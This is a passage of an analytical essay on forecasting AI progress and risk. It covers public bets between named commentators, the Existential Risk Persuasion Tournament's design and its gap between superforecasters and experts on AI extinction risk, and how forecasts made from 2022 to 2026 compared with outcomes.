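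A larger bet followed in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Ho alone could lose $200,000, but nobody has put money in escrow, and the bettors rely on each other's reputations.

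Someone can also bet that the AI business will collapse. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a critic of AI companies called Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from a trader on a crash by the end of 2026. (The trader's name is also Marcus, but he isn't Gary Marcus.) Remmelt wins if at least two of these things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
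- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the bet ends.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, which gave him an expected profit of about $2,500. The trader put Remmelt's chance at about 4% and so expected to profit by about $3,800.

Remmelt has effectively lost the bet. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing by more than 100% a year after their revenues reached the billions, and that Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Both companies are far above their revenue limits, so even a collapse at Nvidia would meet only one of the bet's conditions.

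His stake is also weak evidence of what he believed. He called the bet a hedge, because he planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise resistance to the weakened companies, so he might have accepted odds slightly worse than he thought fair.

If both sides of a bet care only about money, the odds imply a probability that lies between their estimates.

| Event | Dividing probability | Above | Below |
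| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight of ten tasks by end of 2027 | 91% | Brundage | Marcus |
| Two of seven milestones by 2030 | 75% | Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu |
| Two of seven milestones by 2026 | 50% | Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu |
| Five A grades on Caplan's exams by 2029 | about 50% | Barnett | Caplan |
| *Annals*-quality papers by 2030 | 25% | Besiroglu | Litt |
| 15% US growth in a year by 2033 | 20% | MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen | Moll, Ho |
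| World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | 17% | Karnofsky | Caplan |
| AI market crash by end of 2026 | 17% | Remmelt | the trader |

In the last four rows, the odds are stronger evidence of what the person betting against the event believes. Moll and Ho had to be at least 80% sure that there would be no year of explosive growth. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen could expect to profit even if they thought such a year quite unlikely, at perhaps 21%, so their bet doesn't prove that serious people expect explosive growth.

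### How wording decides the winner

To bet, two people have to turn a broad disagreement into an event that somebody can check, and the person with the better view of AI may lose on that event. Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up, and he expected it by 2029, not necessarily by 2026. If both expectations come true, he will have lost $5,000 despite being right about the crash.

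Two terms of the Olympiad forecasts were unsettled, the open-source requirement and the deadline. The original challenge required the winning AI to be open-source, with its code public before the contest began, which would have excluded the private experimental models of Google and OpenAI. Yudkowsky objected to the rule at the time and forecast only the technical ability. azsantosk (2023), in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, dropped the same condition from a bet with Michael Vassar. Christiano acknowledged that the deadline was unclear in notes on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, but the final version required an AI built before that summer's contest, so an AI that reached gold standard in November would have met only the first deadline.

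A single word in a bet's terms can matter as much as the date. Barnett and Besiroglu had set a threshold of 80% in *every* MMLU subject. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% across the subjects in 2023, but Barnett doubted that it had reached 80% in each one. He conceded anyway because he thought that winning on a technicality wouldn't be very interesting.

The growth bettors tried to close such gaps in advance. They agreed to measure growth in output per person from its previous peak, so that a recovery from a slump, which has nothing to do with AI, wouldn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18% that year, but by zero under the bet's terms. The bettors also specified that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. If a figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for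 the government's third estimate.

Other bets are settled by the judgement of one of the bettors. Caplan decides whether it is "plausible" that world output has quadrupled, and has agreed to count things that official statistics might miss, such as goods that AIs make for themselves in outer space. He is also the judge of his own exam bet, as Litt was of the *Annals* bet. This makes it easier to reach a sensible verdict in a strange future, but the other side has to trust an opponent. Karnofsky's acceptance of these terms is therefore evidence of his opinion of Caplan's honesty at least as much as of his views on AI.

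### Milestones and danger

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage disagree sharply about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, but both worry about fast progress. Brundage expects it and thinks there should be ways to slow it down, while Marcus fears it if work on aligning AI with human values doesn't keep up. The outcome of their bet wouldn't show that either was wrong to worry.

Besiroglu is an example of the opposite combination. He won money from Litt by betting that AI would soon do excellent mathematics. Yet according to the notes for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast episode published a month after he made that bet, he and his colleague Ege Erdil expected general AI no earlier than 2045 and rejected the whole "alignment" framing. His win is evidence of skill in forecasting AI's mathematical ability, but it is hardly a reason to adopt the fears of other people who expected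 rapid progress, since he didn't share them.

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines at least two estimates, the chance that AI reaches some milestone and the chance that catastrophe follows. Suppose Ann and Ben both see an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most scientific research by 2035. Ann thinks such an AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Ben thinks 1%. If catastrophe can happen only after this milestone, Ann's overall risk is 40% and Ben's is 0.8%, but they agree about the milestone and so have nothing to bet on before 2035. If the AI arrives, their estimates rise to 50% and 1%, and they still disagree as much as before. Carol gives the milestone a 20% chance and agrees with Ann about what would follow, so her overall risk is 10%. She could lose a large bet to Ben on the milestone while being far more worried about catastrophe than he is.

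People who are more worried about AI can even end up betting against an economic boom. When Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for a disagreement, Yudkowsky said that the world economy doubling within four years, before the world ends, seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so a boom like the one MacAskill has bet on would fit Christiano's view better, even though Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about survival. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world was close, and they had trouble finding a fair time for Yudkowsky to collect.

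A milestone can still bear on danger if a forecaster explains the connection beforehand, as Christiano did for the Olympiad. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden surge in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He also listed topics it would provide little evidence about, including deep facts about intelligence and whether progress in crowded fields is continuous. When the gold medal came, one reader of his post had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

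## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its gap between groups

A bet on a milestone leaves the question of danger open, and a bet on extinction usually involves only two people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about catastrophe to a much larger group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. (Some summaries swap the two figures.)

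The plan came from Ezra Karger, an economist who is now the institute's research director, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work had identified the superforecasters. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that people often cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, although these were one man's opinion. He and Tetlock could find no systematic survey. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

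### Stages and payments

About 500 people applied, and research assistants used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. The participants then went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and explained them, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the subjects. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
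3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and participants could revise again.
4. Each team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and could make final changes.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that the tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to answer the ones about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation and argument.

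The organisers advertised between $2,000 and $10,000 for at least three hours' work a week, depending on engagement and accuracy. They rewarded three things:

- **Accuracy.** The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and used a proper scoring rule to decide who had forecast the short-run questions well.
- **Persuasion.** Participants voted for the teammates whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.
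- **Predicting others.** On the long-run questions, participants also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came.

The institute did not pay participants for the accuracy of their own forecasts for 2100. Karger says its report mainly uses these unpaid forecasts, which include all the well-known figures.

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as a cause killing more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. They counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. Neither definition covers AI taking permanent control of the world but leaving most people alive, although many people who warn about AI would call that an existential catastrophe.

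### Estimates for 2100

The table gives each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. The experts for each cause are those who specialise in it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
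| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The groups were 10 percentage points apart on AI catastrophe and less than 3 apart on AI extinction. But the experts' estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters', so someone willing to pay for safety in proportion to that risk would pay eight times as much if they accepted the experts' estimate.

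The superforecasters still saw a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 800 million people, though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely. Like the experts, they considered AI the most likely of the named causes of extinction.

The groups also differed little on what AI would be able to do. The superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2060, and the experts expected one by 2046. The superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts by 2038. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. The AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%.

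In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. On this assumption, the superforecasters who replied put extinction at 1%, compared with their earlier estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough, because only about twenty experts answered and the second question covered extinction from any cause. The ratio between the groups only fell from about nine to six, whereas assuming a date should have removed most of the gap if they had disagreed mainly about when such AI would arrive. Most of the participants, like Ann and Ben, agreed about the milestone and disagreed about what would follow.

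Four months of argument changed little. In their first, private forecasts, the superforecasters put extinction by AI at 0.5% and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, both groups had lowered their forecasts, to 0.38% and 3%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger gives even this convergence little weight, because people who talk to each other don't make independent forecasts, and because news about AI safety might have reassured the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, including the most active participants.

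### Why the groups disagreed

One possible reason is that people stopped trying. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. A participant wrote there that one pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question, and their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further.

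The two groups already differed by a factor of twelve before anyone had read a teammate's comment, so fading effort can't explain how the gap arose, though it may explain why it lasted. In a later project, people on both sides spent much longer on AI alone and still hardly converged.

A better explanation is that the groups used past rates differently. They agreed about extinction from natural causes, where the geological record shows how often large asteroids strike. No such record exists for extinction by AI. Superforecasters argued that AI had disappointed people before, that governments would restrict dangerous systems, and that it would be extremely hard to hunt down people on remote islands. More worried participants expected rapid progress to continue and thought that people would keep handing tasks to AI because it was so useful. The forecasts of economic growth fit this too, because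 the world economy has never grown by close to 15% in a year. But the gap was almost as wide for nuclear war, which isn't a new danger, so whether a relevant past rate exists seems to matter more than whether the technology is new.

Recruitment probably mattered as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, as quoted by another commenter on its announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major threat. Karger acknowledges the link and describes the experts as a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on such questions.

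In an extreme case, recruitment alone could have produced most of the gap in estimates of total extinction risk. As a rough calculation, suppose the 42% all gave high estimates and the other 58% answered just as the superforecasters did. The experts' median would then be a figure that only about 14% of superforecasters exceeded. That figure could be close to 6%, since at least a tenth of superforecasters seem to have put extinction at 7% or more. Even then, the experts wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because people may go to these meetups after finding the arguments convincing.

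Some evidence also goes against this explanation. A commenter noticed that the nuclear experts' extinction estimate was more than five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, even though Ord is a leading effective altruist and his estimate covers more outcomes than extinction. If the experts had simply brought the movement's views with them, their estimate should have been closer to his.

Selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join a long forecasting exercise. Three superforecasters he tried to recruit told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. The superforecasters who did join may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

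General disposition may also explain the gap, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. That could be reasonable, since AI might help someone design a virus or make a nuclear war more likely, but Clancy points out that the pattern extends to disasters AI can't cause. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that something like an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

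Clancy takes this as a sign that the experts are too pessimistic. He argues that pessimists may be drawn to the study of catastrophe, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail. The second half of this argument is weakened by the fact that forecasts about ordinary years rarely reveal whether someone underrates a disaster that happens once in several centuries. A consistent view of the world could also explain the pattern. Someone who thinks governments cope badly with shocks should expect more deaths from both a volcano and AI. And pessimism can't be the whole reason for the gap, since the two groups gave the same estimate for extinction from natural causes.

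Finally, people may be bad at expressing small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the medians of the tournament's two groups. It then showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median for AI fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Many of them may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked a convenient number to express it.

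Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Both groups gave very small numbers for asteroids, so they can use them when they have a reason to. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the absolute level of all these estimates, but it doesn't explain why experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters.

Past rates and recruitment seem the most convincing explanations for the gap. The tournament can't separate them, because people who think AI will break with past patterns are more likely to study its dangers, and so more likely to qualify as experts.

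### When no feedback is coming

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for why four months of discussion moved neither side much. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing faint clues about the future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. Forecasters who are badly wrong about 2024 will soon find out, but they are unlikely ever to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100.

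The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

The theory predicts the first finding, but honest and careful believers would produce the same pattern. Most people who fear AI think the danger will come from systems far more capable than those of 2022, so they had no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. Something that doubles every ten years grows by only 15% in two years, but after 78 years it is more than 200 times as large. Two people who disagree about whether growth will be exponential or flat can therefore make nearly identical forecasts for the first few years.

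The second finding is more damaging because it shows that the most worried participants made a measurable mistake. They may have assumed that others shared their views, or spent too much time with people who did. But misjudging other forecasters' views doesn't mean they were wrong about the danger.

The theory applies equally to the superforecasters. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 0.38% chance won't have that forecast tested before 2100 either, and can look for confirming evidence just as freely.

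### The cost of a forecast for 2100

A scored forecast is a costly signal only if a bad score can harm the forecaster. Promising to pay for accurate forecasts of extinction would not have solved the problem, because a scoring rule stops being proper when nobody can be paid under one of the outcomes. Suppose the institute had offered each participant a payment in 2101 that shrank as their Brier score rose. It could pay only if humanity had survived, and in that case the score would be r², where r is the reported probability of extinction. The best report would therefore be zero, whatever the forecaster believed.

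The question about AI catastrophe doesn't have this problem, since most people could survive one. But the penalty for misreporting a belief would still be tiny. If each point of Brier score were worth $100, someone who believed 12% and reported 2% would lose an expected $1. At 2% interest, a dollar due in 78 years is worth about 21 cents today, and few participants would live that long.

The bonuses for forecasts about 2024 and 2030 were a real incentive, but they couldn't reveal who was worried about AI, because the institute found little difference between the short-run forecasts of the most and least worried thirds of participants. The two groups clearly disagreed in their forecasts for 2100, but a participant could have exaggerated those without losing money.

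Participants still had little to gain by lying, because an exaggerated forecast under an anonymous username brings no fame. Camping's followers also chose in private, but anyone who was only pretending to believe would have given up real money. The XPT forecasts for 2100 are credible in the way that answers to a careful anonymous survey are, and the tournament's prizes add little to that credibility.

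One of the other two rewards depended on predicting what superforecasters would say. Participants who misjudged this lost money, but they could still report any personal forecast without penalty. The other reward, a set of prizes for persuasion, depended on teammates' votes, so it rewarded arguments that teammates found useful, whether or not the conclusions were correct.

### Superforecasters or experts?

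Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to see less risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at this task put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy reasons that those who knew what others would say probably understood the others' arguments best.

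They may also just have had more typical opinions. If a participant assumes that everyone agrees with her and puts extinction at 3%, her prediction will be two points too high for the superforecasters and three points too low for the experts. If she puts it at 32%, she will miss by 31 and 26 points. She would predict better in the first case without understanding the other participants any better. This could explain why people with extreme views predicted badly, but not why the experts who predicted best were so far below their own group's median of 6%. Superforecasters also beat experts at this task mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom some of them had been discussing forecasts for years.

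Clancy adds some evidence from track records, which he admits is thin. In one study, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at guessing the effects of development programmes two to nine years later, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range. In another, experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their midpoint estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was one. The experts may have been too pessimistic, but if attacks occur independently and 2.75 was the right expectation, there was about a 24% chance of one or none.

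One argument for trusting the experts is that the superforecasters earned their record on short-run questions about things like elections, prices and protests. Karger says that if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, there is good reason to defer to them. Past rates can also mislead, as Caplan found with his exam bet.

Some low estimates may also come from ignorance of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Their lack of concern could instead explain their unfamiliarity, since unworried people have little reason to read about safety. Ignorance is also a weaker explanation for the low estimates of the XPT's superforecasters, who had months to hear the case for worry, although some of the discussions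 were poor.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed some of the strongest performers in another forecasting competition, including a group called Samotsvety, and noted that most of them gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology. These are a few hand-picked cases from overlapping social circles, so they show only that skilled forecasters can be worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the experts were more accurate about AI progress, but it found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views of risk.

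Knowledge of AI is most useful for predicting what AI will be able to do, and the groups' forecasts about that were fairly close. The probability that a powerful AI would kill everyone also depends on weapons, governments and how people respond to an emergency, and AI researchers have no special expertise in these. Superforecasters may know more about politics, but no forecaster has a record of predicting conflicts between humans and machines.

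Clancy gives about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, though he mainly has engineered pandemics in mind. Applying those weights to AI gives a weighted average of the two medians of about 1% for extinction and 4.5% for catastrophe. The higher estimate has a large effect even at a weight of one quarter. The average for extinction falls below 0.5% only if the superforecasters get more than 95% of the weight. Karger warns that the true risk may lie outside the range between the groups.

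The two groups disagreed less about what should be done. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

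## How the tournament's first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare forecasts from 2022 with what happened. (It counts 172 questions in total, probably because it treats each date attached to a question as a separate question.) The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. They test how well people forecast about two or three years ahead, and can't show who is right about extinction by 2100.

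### Four results on AI

The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. For the three benchmark scores, this is presumably the probability of a score at least that high.

| Result | What it measures | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | Competition problems in mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
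| QuALITY score | Understanding of passages several thousand words long | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Very hard problems set for the best school students | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters were further off, giving these results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. A single surprise at 10% would not show poor forecasting, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The Olympiad result also surprised specialists outside the tournament, including Paul Christiano, who had given it an 8% chance.

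Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

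On both AI and climate, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts who simply tend to expect more change in their own fields would produce the same pattern, so the AI results are weaker evidence of special insight than they appear.

### Accuracy on all the questions

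Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this gap could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

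However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which carried on as before. Like Caplan's reliance on base rates, the no-change rule failed to predict the jump in AI's abilities.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. To see how combining can help, suppose two people put an event at 10% and 50%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while a combined forecast of 30% scores 0.09. If it does happen, their average is 0.53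 and the combined forecast scores 0.49.

The XPT's main estimates for 2100 are also medians, so they should be more accurate than a typical participant's. But a median doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will progress.

### The 65-to-1 error

If the four AI results were independent evidence, the ratios in the table could be multiplied together, and would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one. Clancy had given odds of three to one that the superforecasters were closer to the truth about existential risk. The results would turn those odds into about 22 to one for the experts. An average of the two groups' medians for extinction by AI, weighted by these odds, would then rise from about 1% to 2.9%, almost the experts' own figure.

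Hardly anyone can have considered the four results independent, because better language models improve at mathematics, exams and reading together. A forecaster who learned of one surprise should have expected more. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a joint chance of one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but these figures reflect the groups' views only if they considered the results independent.

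Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and each of the four results has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. Suppose also that the experts give fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%. The experts would then put each result at about 22% and the superforecasters at about 10%, which is close to their real averages. The first result favours the experts by 2.2 to one. After seeing it, both groups should think fast progress very likely, so the next three results would hardly surprise either group. All four together favour the experts by only 2.5 to one, while multiplying the separate ratios as if the results were independent would give 23 to one.

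The real results were probably a little more independent than that, because the Olympiad gold came from a later kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. A fair update on the speed of AI progress would favour the experts by about three or four to one.

The update on danger should be much smaller. The superforecasters had put the chance of extinction at 1% if general AI arrived by 2070, and the experts had put it at 6%. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, faster progress is a reason to move their overall estimate of AI risk towards 1%, but it doesn't show that 6% is a better answer. People who were right about AI's abilities may still understand AI better in general, which might justify an update of 1.5:1. Clancy's odds would then fall from 3:1 to 2:1, and the weighted estimate of extinction by AI would rise from about 1% to 1.3%.

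### Accuracy and worry

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A strong link between short-run accuracy and views on extinction risk would have been surprising, because the most and least worried participants had made similar short-run forecasts. The test could also have missed a weak link. Even with scores for all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a few dozen questions measure skill only roughly. If half the variation in accuracy was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14. So good short-run forecasters may have slightly better judgement about extinction, but this tournament doesn't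 show whether better judgement favours higher or lower estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but treats applying their methods to long-run questions as an open problem.

### Worried forecasters on 2025

A later survey, analysed by Epoch AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people who were much more worried about AI than the XPT's superforecasters. The newsletter AI Digest had recruited them mainly from its readers and followers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

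| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
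| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks, though the accuracy of their FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was well below the eventual result and the median after it was somewhat too high, so the two errors largely cancelled.

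Respondents did worse on AI's effects on the world than on the benchmarks. They could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Some respondents had also expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of public concern, but this did not happen.

The questions most directly about danger concerned OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training, so even this worried group had underestimated a dangerous ability. The higher rating is OpenAI's judgement of what its model could help someone do, and doesn't mean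 that anyone has been harmed.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group forecast the benchmark results slightly better, but equally skilled groups would differ by at least that much about 39% of the time. These results give no reason to trust one group's dates over the other's.

### Eighteen months of faster progress

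Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results available by October. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Some of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed that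 in July.

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. If that chance were spread evenly over the years, it would be about 6% by the end of 2026. Todd reports that AI solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A second was solved in November, when Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models, as Aaronson described.

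Todd's ranking of the groups needs some caution because he chose which forecasts to compare and had already argued publicly that general AI might arrive by 2030. But the panel's own reports also show forecasts that were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

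A comment on that report makes the jump look less dramatic. The 33% was five problems out of 15, and although the earlier leading models had each solved only one problem, together they had solved three. A score on so few problems can rise sharply without a similar improvement in general ability.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task an AI can complete, in hours of skilled human work. In spring 2026, experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

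Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

### Predictions that were too fast

Well-known individuals often made the opposite mistake. *2025 in AI predictions* checked a collection of public predictions about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best result was 37.2%. Miles Brundage apparently expected AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage to arrive in 2025, which the collection rates as probably false. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

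These findings are compatible with those for the panel and the XPT. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make a striking prediction about next year, so a collection of such predictions will overrepresent them. Panel members all answer the same question, whether or not they have anything striking to say.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a useful test because it forecasts very fast progress and includes many numerical predictions. It describes AI taking over the work of AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress would take 16 months.

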